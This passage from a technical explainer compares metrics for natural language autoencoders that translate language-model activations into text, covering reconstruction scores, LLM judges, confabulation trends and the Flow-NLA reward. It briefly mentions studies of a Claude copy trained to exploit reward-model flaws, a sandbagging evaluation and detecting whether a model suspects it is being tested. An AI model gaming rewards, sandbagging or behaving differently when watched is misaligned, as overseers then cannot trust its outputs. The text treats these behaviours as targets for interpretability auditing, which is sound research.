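| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.11 | 0.44 |

The corrected cosine is always higher than FVE here because its zero point is lower. A system that always predicts the mean has an FVE of 0, while one that returns an unrelated activation has an FVE of −1 and a corrected cosine of 0. In these cases $\tilde r = (1+\mathrm{FVE})/2$, so a corrected cosine of 0.5 is equivalent to an FVE of 0.

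Chalnev's reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the original activations. This could be as good as a typical NLA after its warm start, or worse than always predicting the mean, depending on the norm of Qwen3-8B's mean activation at that layer.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* uses a centred version of the corrected cosine, which subtracts the mean activation before the comparison. This subtraction already achieves most of the correction, and the measured floor was −0.001. On web text, the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84. If its reconstructions lie about as far from the mean as the real activations do, this corresponds to an FVE of roughly 0.68. The NLA's own page gives an FVE of 0.752 on different text, so 0.84 and 0.752 describe similar performance even though 0.84 sounds much better.

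In the same paper, the AR's score dropped to 0.27 when it was given the original text instead of the explanation, and to 0.24 when it was given a paraphrase of the text. The target computed the activation from the original text, but the AR was trained only on explanations, which describe the text and what is likely to come next. The paper attributes part of the gap to this specialisation, though not most of it. By the conversion above, a score of 0.27 is an FVE of about −0.46, which is worse than predicting the mean.

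### Finding the right activation among many

Reconstruction can be scored by retrieval, which means matching each reconstructed vector to the activation it came from. Chalnev took 1,000 activations, generated a description of each, and converted every description back into a vector. Of the 1,000 activations, the original was the nearest to the reconstructed vector 95.7% of the time and among the nearest five 99.1% of the time. Random guessing would get 0.1% and 0.5%.

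These numbers are compatible with a cosine of only 0.8 because the reconstruction only has to be closer to the original than to the other 999 activations. If unrelated activations have an average cosine of 0.36, a reconstruction at 0.8 usually meets this condition by a wide margin. Chalnev treats the result as a sanity check, which mostly confirms that the round trip works and provides little evidence about whether the descriptions are good.

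The difficulty of the task depends on the candidates. A description that mentions only a cooking recipe is enough to find the right activation among news reports and computer code, but it would be much less useful if all 1,000 activations came from recipes. A larger pool also makes the task harder, because it is more likely to contain an activation similar to the right one.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* ran the matching in the other direction, comparing one activation with the AR's reconstructions from several explanations. For each of 40 conversations, it tested the correct explanation against eight that described activations from other conversations. The reconstruction from the correct explanation was closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative explanation differed from the correct one in a single claim, the correct explanation's reconstruction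 was closer only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The reward helps explain this difference. It compares each reconstruction with one target, so an explanation doesn't have to rule out alternatives. Explanations of different conversations still end up far apart because reconstructing different activations requires different content. This doesn't establish whether a high score makes an individual claim likely to be true.

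### The effect of layer and text

Each NLA uses activations from a single layer, and both parts of the FVE formula change with the layer. The mean activation may have a larger norm at one layer than at another, so the arithmetic for two models also applies to two layers of the same model.

The layer also affects what an explanation can reveal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a copy of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training. An NLA trained on a layer just before the copy's midpoint produced explanations that mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the invented study that had taught the copy about it. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the copy didn't mention reward models, although they often mentioned individual biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes.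 If the activation at the later layer no longer contained the connection between these biases and reward models, a better FVE there wouldn't have helped reveal it.

In the rhyming couplet experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the target's activation with the reconstruction from the "mouse" explanation, instead of adding a difference vector. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. They suggest that the Opus NLA may read a layer where the plan has less influence on the output, but they also consider it possible that the plan is spread over several tokens or that the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

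The choice of text affects FVE because activations have a larger variance on a more varied corpus. Suppose that activations within one genre have a variance of 0.3 and an NLA's average error is 0.15. FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. If we add a second genre with the same variance and error but a different mean, and the difference in means adds 0.2 to the total variance, FVE rises to 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7, although no reconstruction has improved.

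On the mixed corpus, an explanation that identifies only the genre can still get a positive FVE. An AR that outputs the average activation of the right genre has an error of 0.3, which gives an FVE of 0.4. On a single genre, the same AR would get an FVE of 0. This dependence on the corpus is a weakness that simulation scores for features share.

NLA researchers have used different mixtures of text. About 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. For the open models, half of the activations in reinforcement learning came from chats. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) followed the recipe of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, but used activations from FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

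FVE also depends on the text used to measure it. The released Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 27B NLAs have an FVE of about 0.75 on the mixture they were trained on, which is half chats and half web pages. It could be lower on other kinds of text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues always divide by the original model's variance on neutral chat prompts, so their FVE isn't on the same scale as the release pages' FVE, even for the same NLA.

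## How do explanations compare between models when quality is measured apart from reconstruction?

FVE can't be used to compare the quality of two models' explanations, because its scale changes with the target, the layer and the text. The alternative is to have a language model judge the explanations without considering reconstruction. Lek and colleagues use three such judges, which together form the most complete system of this kind for NLAs.

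### Three judges with different information

The utility judge, which works from the explanation without the source text, answers three kinds of question:

| Task | What the judge has to pick | Examples | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | a property of the text, such as its topic, sentiment, tense or language | 1,344, from 12 tasks | 2–14 |
| Suffix selection | the true next 32 tokens | 500 | 10 |
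| Response behaviour | whether the target answered, refused or asked for clarification | 248 | 3 |

Random guessing would get 10% on suffix selection but 50% on a classification task with two options, so 80% on classification is only 30 points above chance. For the behaviour task, Lek and colleagues take the activation at the first token of the target's reply, and a first token like "Sorry" already reveals much of the answer.

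The source-support judge also sees the text up to the point of the activation, and has to quote it whenever it labels a claim as supported or contradicted. *Assertion risk* is the share of claims that are contradicted or unsupported. *Confabulated token coverage* is the share of the explanation's tokens that these claims take up. If three of the five claims in a 60-token explanation are contradicted or unsupported, and they take up 18 tokens, its assertion risk is 60% and its coverage is 30%. Neither measure counts predictions about how the text continues or statements about the target's internal computation, since the judge can't confirm them from the source.

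The writing judge counts defects in clarity, coherence and economy, and a defect counts only if the judge quotes the exact words. Lek and colleagues stop every explanation after 150 tokens, and an unfinished sentence is a clarity defect, so the cutoff could add defects to the count for an NLA that tends to write long explanations.

An example from *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* shows why it helps to score truth and usefulness separately. The source text announces a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. A standard NLA attributed the event to a student organization and named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. Another NLA, trained throughout with rewards for true claims and penalties for false ones, described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", probably at a university. The second explanation contains fewer errors,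 but mainly because it is less specific. It would score better on assertion risk alone, even if it were too vague to answer most questions about the text.

### Who lent the book?

Many classification questions can be answered from a text's topic alone. To check whether an explanation contains more than the topic, Lek and colleagues compare it with a *hard negative*, the explanation of a closely related text for which the same question has a different answer.

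In their example, the texts are "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent the book. The judge answers twice, once from the explanation of the right text and once from the explanation of the other one. The score is the log ratio of the probabilities it gives to the correct answer $y$:

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y\mid z_{\text{hard}})}$$

With "Alice lent Bob a book" as the source, the correct answer is Alice. The probabilities below are invented:

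| Matched explanation | Hard negative | P(Alice), matched | P(Alice), hard negative | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| somebody lends a book | somebody lends a book | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Alice lends Bob a book | Bob lends Alice a book | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| Bob lends Alice a book | Alice lends Bob a book | 0.2 | 0.9 | −1.50 |

An explainer that gets the topic right but leaves out who did what scores zero, and one that swaps the two people scores below zero.

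The score is the sum of a gain from the matched explanation and a penalty from the hard negative. In the middle row, a judge with no explanation would give Alice a probability of 0.5. The matched explanation raises this to 0.9, a gain of log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59, and the hard negative lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2, a penalty of log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. The total is 1.50.

In the second half of training, the NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained had average gains of 0.31 to 0.49 and penalties of 0.91 to 1.86. These averages mean that the judge typically gave the correct answer a probability of 0.68 to 0.82 with the matched explanation and 0.08 to 0.20 with the hard negative, so the explanations contained details specific to their own text. The penalties are much larger than the gains partly because, starting from a probability of 0.5, the gain can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the penalty has no upper limit.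 A single pair on which the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01 adds a penalty of 3.9. The gain is therefore the safer measure of how much a reader learns from an explanation.

The actual pairs are also probably easier than the Alice and Bob example. Lek and colleagues matched texts by shared vocabulary within each of the 12 classification datasets. Each dataset has 112 texts, and they had to pair nearly all of them. Two texts from such a small set will rarely differ only in who did what to whom, so many pairs presumably differ in several ways that an explanation could capture.

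Fine distinctions are much harder to detect through the AR. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, the correct explanation scored better than a version with one false claim only slightly more often than chance, and increasing the number of false claims to two or four made little difference. That test alters an explanation, while the hard-negative test substitutes the explanation of another text, so the results aren't directly comparable. They still suggest that an explanation can contain details that help a reader but barely affect the reconstruction.

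### Scores for seven open-model NLAs

Lek and colleagues evaluated the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, and three that they trained themselves with the same recipe. All the numbers are percentages:

| NLA | Target | Classification | Suffix | Behaviour (macro-F1) | Assertion risk | Token coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.8 |
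| Released | Gemma-3-12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Released | Gemma-3-27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Released | Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 56.9 |
| Rerun | Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7 | 97.6 | 74.9 | 83.7 | 68.3 |
| Rerun | Gemma-3-12B | 84.2 | 96.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 44.2 |
| Rerun | Apertus-v1.5-8B | 77.5 | 96.0 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 41.5 |

The released NLAs averaged 1.78 to 2.45 writing defects per explanation, and the reruns 1.38 to 1.63.

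For the released NLAs, a judge that sees only the explanation classifies the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time, although the text contradicts or fails to support 76% to 93% of the explanation's claims. Both can be true because the two measures test different levels of detail. The explanation that gave three wrong versions of Di'Jonn Grizzell's name would still be enough to answer questions about language or topic, but each invented name can count as a separate false claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern with Opus 4.6, where claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about its details. Assertion risk also leaves out predictions about the next words, which make up a large part of NLA explanations, so a risk of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the explanation is false.

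These explanations are decent evidence of what kind of text the model was processing, but poor evidence of any particular fact in it.

Some columns do not distinguish well between NLAs. Suffix selection is close to its maximum for all seven. If the nine wrong continuations come from unrelated documents, the topic alone would usually rule them out. The behaviour score comes from only 248 conversations, and macro-F1 gives equal weight to answers, refusals and requests for clarification, however rare each is. If a target asked for clarification ten times, each request the judge missed would lower recall for that category by ten points. The reference labels also come from each target's own replies, so the mix of categories differs between targets. I would therefore be cautious about reading much into Llama's 65.1.

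Classification is the most informative of the three utility scores. With 1,344 examples, its sampling error is about one point, which could explain the gap between the two Gemma NLAs but not the released Qwen NLA's lower score.

Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B at the same layers as Anthropic and got almost the same classification accuracy. But assertion risk was 9 points lower for Qwen, and token coverage was 23 points lower for Gemma. They trained only on web pages, without the chats used for the released NLAs, and used warm-start summaries written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they also replaced the reconstruction reward, in a variant called Flow-NLA, Gemma's assertion risk fell to 60.8%, with classification accuracy still at 83.8%. Assertion risk varies by 16 points across Anthropic's four released NLAs, so changes in training can matter about as much as the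 choice of target model.

### Anthropic's five evaluations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated their NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in five settings where they could predict some of what the activation should contain. Classification and choosing the right continuation resemble the tasks that Lek and colleagues later used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether explanations reveal traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation.

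In the *CoT Hints* evaluation, the target model is given about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square next to one option. The squares mark either the correct answer every time or a wrong answer every time, and the evaluation tests whether the explanation correctly reports which. *Safety Sandbagging* is about the reasons behind a reply, such as whether the assistant answered as it did out of ethical concern.

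A language model that could read the whole input would probably do well on all five tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the tasks to compare NLAs with each other, mainly at different points in one training run, and don't claim that an NLA is the best tool for any of them.

The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three NLAs but the best results on four of the five evaluations. This is a useful counterexample to the idea that a higher FVE in one model than in another means better explanations, but it is weaker evidence that Opus has the best explanations. If the three NLAs were equally good and the five results independent, there would still be about a 14% chance that one of them came first on at least four evaluations. Opus may also represent the relevant facts more clearly than the Haiku models do, which would make its activations easier for an equally good explainer to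 describe.

Like Anthropic's evaluation, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses black squares, but here they mark the correct answer in 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. The judge must decide from the explanation whether the square caused the target's wrong answer. The researchers know whether it did because they also ran each question without the misleading square. Anthropic's version tests for a fact in the text, while this one tests for what the model would have done without the square, so an NLA could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

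### Why the scores don't rank companies

Each AV starts as a copy of its target, so the rows of the open-model table differ in both explainer and target. The table therefore can't show whether Alibaba, Google, Meta or the Swiss developers of Apertus have the model that explains activations best. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train explainers from different companies on the activations of one target, as Li and colleagues did for SAE features.

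The number of training steps and the compute also varied among the three Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues had no training settings for Apertus, so they used those for Qwen2.5-7B, the closest model in size. Apertus has the lowest classification score in their table, and settings tuned for it might have raised that score.

Even within one model, the best layer depends on what a researcher is looking for. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tested an NLA for Qwen3-8B on six copies of the model with secret words. The NLA revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an early layer, although it had trained only on activations from layer 24. Comparing models at one layer each could therefore favour whichever model holds the relevant information at its chosen layer.

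Some evaluations also stop working when the target becomes more capable. The same paper tests whether explanations reveal things that Qwen3-8B can't reliably report from the text, such as a writer's native language. Claude Opus 4.8 infers much of this from the text alone, so the test would measure something else if Opus were the target. The hint test needs a model that sometimes follows misleading hints, and a fabrication test in the paper needs one that makes up facts when a tool is broken. The usable examples therefore differ between targets, and their difficulty probably does too.

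The two studies also used different judges and questions. Lek and colleagues point out that their classification scores roughly match the 78% to 86% for the Claude NLAs, but Anthropic hasn't released its evaluation code. The similar scores don't show that Claude's explanations and those of the open models are equally informative.

### How reliable are the judges?

All of these scores depend on the model that does the grading. The studies checked their judges in different ways:

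| Study | Material | Judge | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | claims about the source text | Claude Haiku 4.5 | "generally reliable", with some errors |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | signs that the target suspects a test | a prompted grader | 97% agreement on 186 hand-graded explanations |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | reports by auditing agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | rubric adjusted to match 22 hand-graded reports |
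| Lek and colleagues | utility, source support and writing | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | exact quotes; both answer orders for hard negatives |
| *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* | most evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1% false positives on fabrication |
| *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* | mentions of an injected concept | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – |

The 97% agreement is the best evidence here that a judge can replace a person, but it covers only whether an explanation shows that the target suspects it is being tested. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 186 explanations showed this. If only one in ten did, a judge that always answered "no" would agree with the researchers 90% of the time.

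Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grade 50 explanations per transcript and count the transcript if even one shows suspicion, so small error rates matter a lot for this measure. If errors were independent and the false-positive rate were 3% per explanation, 78% of ordinary transcripts would count. The grader flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Its false-positive rate on ordinary text must therefore be far below 3%.

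The check on the auditing grader is weaker. Two of the researchers adjusted its rubric until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports, so that agreement is only weak evidence of its accuracy on new reports. But they froze the rubric before applying it to all the runs, so they could not adjust it to suit the results.

Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on automated judgments, and they report no comparison with human grading. The required quotes make it harder for the judge to invent evidence. But the "unsupported" label needs no quote, so a judge that overlooks a relevant sentence could apply it wrongly. Swapping the order of the answers cancels any preference for option A or B, but it doesn't correct a consistent misreading of the explanation. The same judge scored every NLA in the paper's table, so a generally harsh judge would raise all the risk scores without necessarily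 changing their order.

Refusals are a smaller problem. Sonnet 4.6 refused to judge about 4% of the explanations in the injected-concept test, and Sonnet 5.5 judged those instead. The refusals probably cluster around concepts or texts that sound dangerous, so those cases may have been judged by a different standard. At 4% of the total, they can't change the overall score by more than four points. In the classification tasks, Lek and colleagues average only over responses they could parse, so their averages would exclude any refusals.

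Question wording can matter more than the differences between NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found shifts of up to ten points for activation oracles from changes as simple as asking "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or asking whether it had answered out of ethical concern. Classification accuracy for the four released NLAs spans only about six points. With an NLA, though, rewording can affect only the judge. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tried 32 wordings of its questions about writers and books, with Qwen3-8B answering them. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the original text for almost every wording, though the size of the advantage varied.

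The credit an explanation gets also depends on what the judge knows. In a mathematics test from the same paper, Opus 4.8 sees the problem, the target's answer and the correct answer, then decides whether the explanation mentions a plausible method. An explanation that names the obvious technique for that type of problem can pass even if the target used a different one. In the hint test, Opus reads the explanation together with 48 others whose correct labels it knows, so it can use patterns that aren't explicit in any of the explanations and that a person reading only one might miss.

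Opus 4.8 rewarded the paper's improved NLA for accurate claims during the last 50 steps of training, then graded the accuracy of its claims in the evaluation. Some of the gain in truthfulness could come from learning what Opus accepts, and grading the claims with another company's model would be a simple way to find out how much.

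## Do explanations improve as reconstruction improves?

Within one training run, the target, the layer and the text stay the same, so a rise in FVE means that reconstruction has improved. Four studies from 2026 graded explanations from successive checkpoints of a run to see whether the explanations improved too. In all four, explanations contained more useful information after some training, but the results differ on whether they also contained more false claims.

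### What happens during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that scores rose with FVE on all five of their evaluations, though some gains were small, such as three points in classification for Opus 4.6. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat, and the writing in the explanations got steadily worse.

Lek and colleagues graded their own NLAs every 100 updates, up to 1,600. The explanations became more specific to their source texts, but assertion risk and writing defects also increased.

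In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and a fifth of the usual number of documents. During reinforcement learning, FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70, while the share of claims that fitted the text fell from 21% to 7.6%.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* covers twelve 500-iteration training runs on Qwen3-8B, using four training recipes with three random seeds each. Scores on every evaluation improved a lot over the first 100 iterations. After that, some kept improving while others stalled or declined.

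| Study | Targets | Useful information | False or unsupported claims | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 | rises | roughly flat | gets worse |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | rises, mostly early | rise by up to 11 points | 0.71–1.00 more defects per explanation |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | – | rise by about 13 points | – |
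| *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* | Qwen3-8B | rises early, then mixed | probably fall at first | – |

Most of the gain in information comes early. Lek and colleagues' hard-negative separation measures whether an explanation fits its own text better than a closely related text. It rose from 0.6 to 1.1 nats after the warm start to between 1.2 and 2.4 nats within a few hundred updates, and its two components levelled off after about 200 updates. FVE grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it keeps rising slowly long after that.

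Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a similar result when they fine-tuned four checkpoints of the Opus 4.6 AV from NLA training to answer questions as activation oracles. The warm-start checkpoint sometimes beat checkpoints that had been through reinforcement learning. In their NLA for the version of Haiku 3.5 that exploits reward models, mentions of reward-model bias spiked about halfway through training and then fell back, for reasons they don't understand. So the last checkpoint of a run isn't necessarily the best.

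In the Qwen3-8B runs, explanations got worse at naming a plausible technique for a mathematics problem and at revealing when a book was written, even as the reconstruction reward continued to rise. The researchers suggest that this information is in the activation but contributes little to reconstructing it. The explanations are at most 150 tokens long, so information that helps the AR more can displace these details. If the researchers are right, more training on the same reward will make the problem worse.

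Scores for finding a secret word or an injected concept rose for most of the run, so the AV may still have been learning to report information that the reward already favours. Scores for judging whether a misleading hint caused the target's answer and for inferring the age of a blog's author hardly changed after iteration 100. The activations may contain little information about either. Even Opus 4.8, reading the text itself, is much worse at inferring a blogger's age than a book's period or a writer's native language.

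### Why the studies disagree about false claims

Lek and colleagues report high correlations between FVE and confabulation across checkpoints: 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. But the confabulation index in these correlations is an average of two things:

$$I(t)=\frac12\left[\frac{R(t)}{R(0)}+\frac{D(t)}{D(0)}\right]$$

$R(t)$ is the assertion risk after $t$ updates, $D(t)$ is the number of writing defects per explanation, and $t=0$ is the end of the warm start. Late in training, $R$ had risen by at most 11 points to around 80%, which is less than 1.2 times its starting value. $D$ had risen by 0.71 to 1.00, to about 1.5, so it had roughly doubled or more. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from worse writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found too. Any two quantities that drift upwards during a run will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the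 other.

This leaves a smaller disagreement, between a flat rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs and a rise of 10 points or so in the open ones. Part of it could come from how each study counts. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, and the source text supports four, contradicts three and doesn't settle the other three. Later in training, the text supports only two, contradicts three and leaves five unsettled:

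| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted, share of all claims | 30% | 30% |
| Contradicted or unsupported (assertion risk) | 60% | 80% |
| Supported, share of the claims the text settles | 57% | 40% |

The first measure is flat, while the other two get worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they measure the rate of verifiably false claims, which sounds closest to the first row, although their judge may also have counted some unsupported details as false. Zhang and Turner's judge skipped claims it couldn't check, as in the last row, and gave partial credit for claims that were partly right.

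The NLAs also differ. Zhang and Turner cite figures for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA showing that 64% of its claims about themes are true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. All three rates are far above the 7.6% for their own NLA, although the Opus NLA had the lower FVE (0.61 compared with 0.70). The Claude explanations can also be about 500 tokens long, while the open-model studies cut theirs off at 150.

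The increase is probably real for Qwen2.5-7B at least, since two teams found it using different judges and warm-start summaries written by different models. It may not hold for every open model, though. The Qwen3-8B study measured claim accuracy among other things, so claim accuracy presumably improved too over the first 100 iterations. Nobody has graded the Claude NLAs and the open ones with the same judge throughout training, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

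Removing a true claim from an explanation hurts reconstruction more than removing a false one, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reason to expect fewer false claims over time. But a false detail can still help the AR more than a true generality. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026), a forum post about an NLA for Qwen3.6-27B, tested this by rewriting explanations. Swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.219 on average, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072, even though a judge found that about 90% of the original specifics had no support in the source text.

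An incorrect name can still help the AR reconstruct an activation if it is similar to the correct one. For a text about Korean court records, the name of a similar Korean source would help more than "a historical document". Training for better reconstruction would therefore favor specific claims, even when the AV lacks the information to get them right. A stronger AV would get more of them right, so this training would add true claims along with false ones, and the share of claims that are true could stay flat. This explanation would fit both results, but no study has tested it.

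The worse writing is less surprising, since the reward doesn't depend on writing quality. Incoherence may even improve reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model rewrite explanations to remove contradictory claims, FVE fell substantially, and possibly by more for later checkpoints. The three wrong versions of Di'Jonn Grizzell's name in one explanation may have helped in this way. If the AV can't tell which name is right, listing several lets the AR predict an activation somewhere between them, which lowers the expected squared error.

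### What squared error can't reward

Many different activations could lead the AV to write the same explanation $z$. The AR sees only $z$, so it has to choose one vector $u$ for all of them. Let $H$ be an activation drawn at random from this group, and let $\mu(z)$ be the group's mean. When $H$ and $u$ both have length 1, the expected error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2-2\,u\cdot\mu(z)$$

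The best $u$ points in the same direction as $\mu(z)$, which gives

$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = 2-2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$$

Even a perfect AR can't do better than this, so an explanation that rules out some activations without changing the mean doesn't change the expected reward.

Lek and colleagues illustrate this with activations that can point in only four directions, all equally likely: right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Their example compares "horizontal" with no explanation, and the last two rows below apply the same formula to other explanations:

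| Explanation | Directions left | Mean | Lowest expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | all four | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "horizontal" | right, left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "right or up" | right, up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |
| "right" | right | (1, 0) | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" each rule out two of the four directions, so they carry the same amount of information (log 2, or about 0.69 nats). But "right or up" removes most of the error, while "horizontal" removes none of it. If the AR guesses "right" when given "horizontal", its error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2, which is no better than guessing without an explanation.

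The example proves that the reward can miss information, but not that it often does. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the groups that fit an explanation will rarely cancel out exactly. More realistically, an explanation might narrow down the possibilities a lot but move the mean only a little, and so receive less reward than it should. Lek and colleagues don't measure how much information NLAs lose this way.

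### Flow-NLA

To reward such information, Lek and colleagues give the AR a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation. The AR then has to work out what the original was:

$$x_t = a_t H + b_t\,\epsilon, \qquad a_t^2+b_t^2=1$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the amounts of activation and noise in the copy. A good explanation rules out candidate activations that the noisy copy alone does not rule out.

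In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation is "right" and the noise is 0.6 times as strong as the signal. After rescaling, the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), which is about as close to "up" as to "right". Without an explanation, the best estimate lies between the two, at roughly (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal", which earned nothing under the old reward, rules out "up", so the best estimate moves to about (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01.

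Flow-NLA's reward adds up the AR's errors in predicting the noise over a range of noise levels:

$$R(h,z) = -\frac12\int_{-8}^{8}\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\lVert \epsilon-\hat\epsilon(x_\lambda,\lambda,z)\rVert^2\,d\lambda, \qquad \lambda=\log\frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

The AR's noise prediction is $\hat\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ is low when the copy is mostly noise and high when it is mostly signal. With ideal predictions, this reward is about log 2 higher for "horizontal" than for no explanation, which is all the information that "horizontal" contains.

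A range of noise levels is necessary because the extremes are uninformative. With almost no noise, the copy reveals the activation, so the explanation hardly matters. With pure noise, the AR has only the explanation to work from, as before, and the limit set by the mean applies again. About 96% of the variation that separated better explanations from worse ones came from $\lambda$ between −4 and 4.

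An earlier version of the reward compared the true activation with samples that the AR generated from an explanation. It failed because the samples became less varied than real activations, even as FVE rose from 0.32 to 0.50. The AR was getting better at predicting the mean but worse at matching the distribution around it, a decline that FVE doesn't measure.

The next table compares Flow-NLA with ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained for the same targets. All scores except defects are percentages:

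| Target | Reward | Classification | Assertion risk | Token coverage | Defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | squared error | 79.7 | 83.7 | 68.3 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 54.7 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | squared error | 84.2 | 77.8 | 44.2 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 33.8 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | squared error | 77.5 | 81.3 | 41.5 | 1.50 |
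| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 38.9 | 0.75 |

Assertion risk is 9 to 17 points lower for all three targets, but 61% to 73% of the claims still lack support. Classification is about the same. Flow-NLA mostly prevents the decline during ordinary training. Its assertion risk and token coverage stay near or below their values after the warm start.

In theory, a reward that credits more information should produce more informative explanations, but the new explanations are only about as informative as the old ones. Hard-negative separation is slightly lower for Qwen and Gemma. Lek and colleagues point out that nothing in the new reward favours claims that the source text supports, so it isn't clear why there are fewer false claims. Perhaps listing several conflicting guesses no longer raises the reward when the noisy copy already narrows down the candidates.

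The two methods differ in more than the reward formula. For example, Flow-NLA scores explanations with a running average of recent versions of the AR, which makes the reward change more gradually. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the whole difference to the reward.

### Giving the verbalizer more to read

Another way to get more information into explanations is to change the AV's input. A standard AV receives one activation from one layer, so it can't report what the target represents only at other layers or tokens. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests two ways to extend this input.

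In the *multilayer* version, the AV receives a token's activations from layers 8 to 35 of Qwen3-8B, while the AR still reconstructs only layer 24. The extra layers made the AV better at reporting concepts injected at layer 12, which the researchers say is unsurprising, and at finding secret words that show up in early layers. On the other evaluations it did about as well as the standard NLA or better. Having the AR reconstruct five layers instead of one brought no clear benefit.

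The *attention-pooling* version adds one more vector, a weighted average over all earlier tokens:

$$z(t)=\sum_{s<t} w_s\,W_V h_{24}(s), \qquad w=\mathrm{softmax}\big(\tau\,\hat q\,\hat K^{\top}\big)$$

The vector $\hat q$ is the current token's layer-24 activation scaled to length 1. The rows of $\hat K$ are learned projections of the earlier activations, also scaled to length 1, so tokens whose projections resemble the current activation get more weight. $W_V$ and $\tau$ are also learned. This version was better than the multilayer version at dating books, presumably because a book's period is easier to judge from many tokens than from one. It made little difference elsewhere.

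Neither extension improved the scores for hint influence or for the age of blog authors. This fits the suggestion that the activations contain little information about either.

The researchers also tried giving the AV the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. The longest passages its explanations copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA. Copying is an efficient way to raise FVE. An AR trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without any explanation, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-token NLA. Much of a high FVE could therefore come from quotation, which adds nothing to what a researcher can already read in the text. The evaluation scores didn't drop noticeably, so the AV was evidently still describing other things.

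### Rewarding true claims

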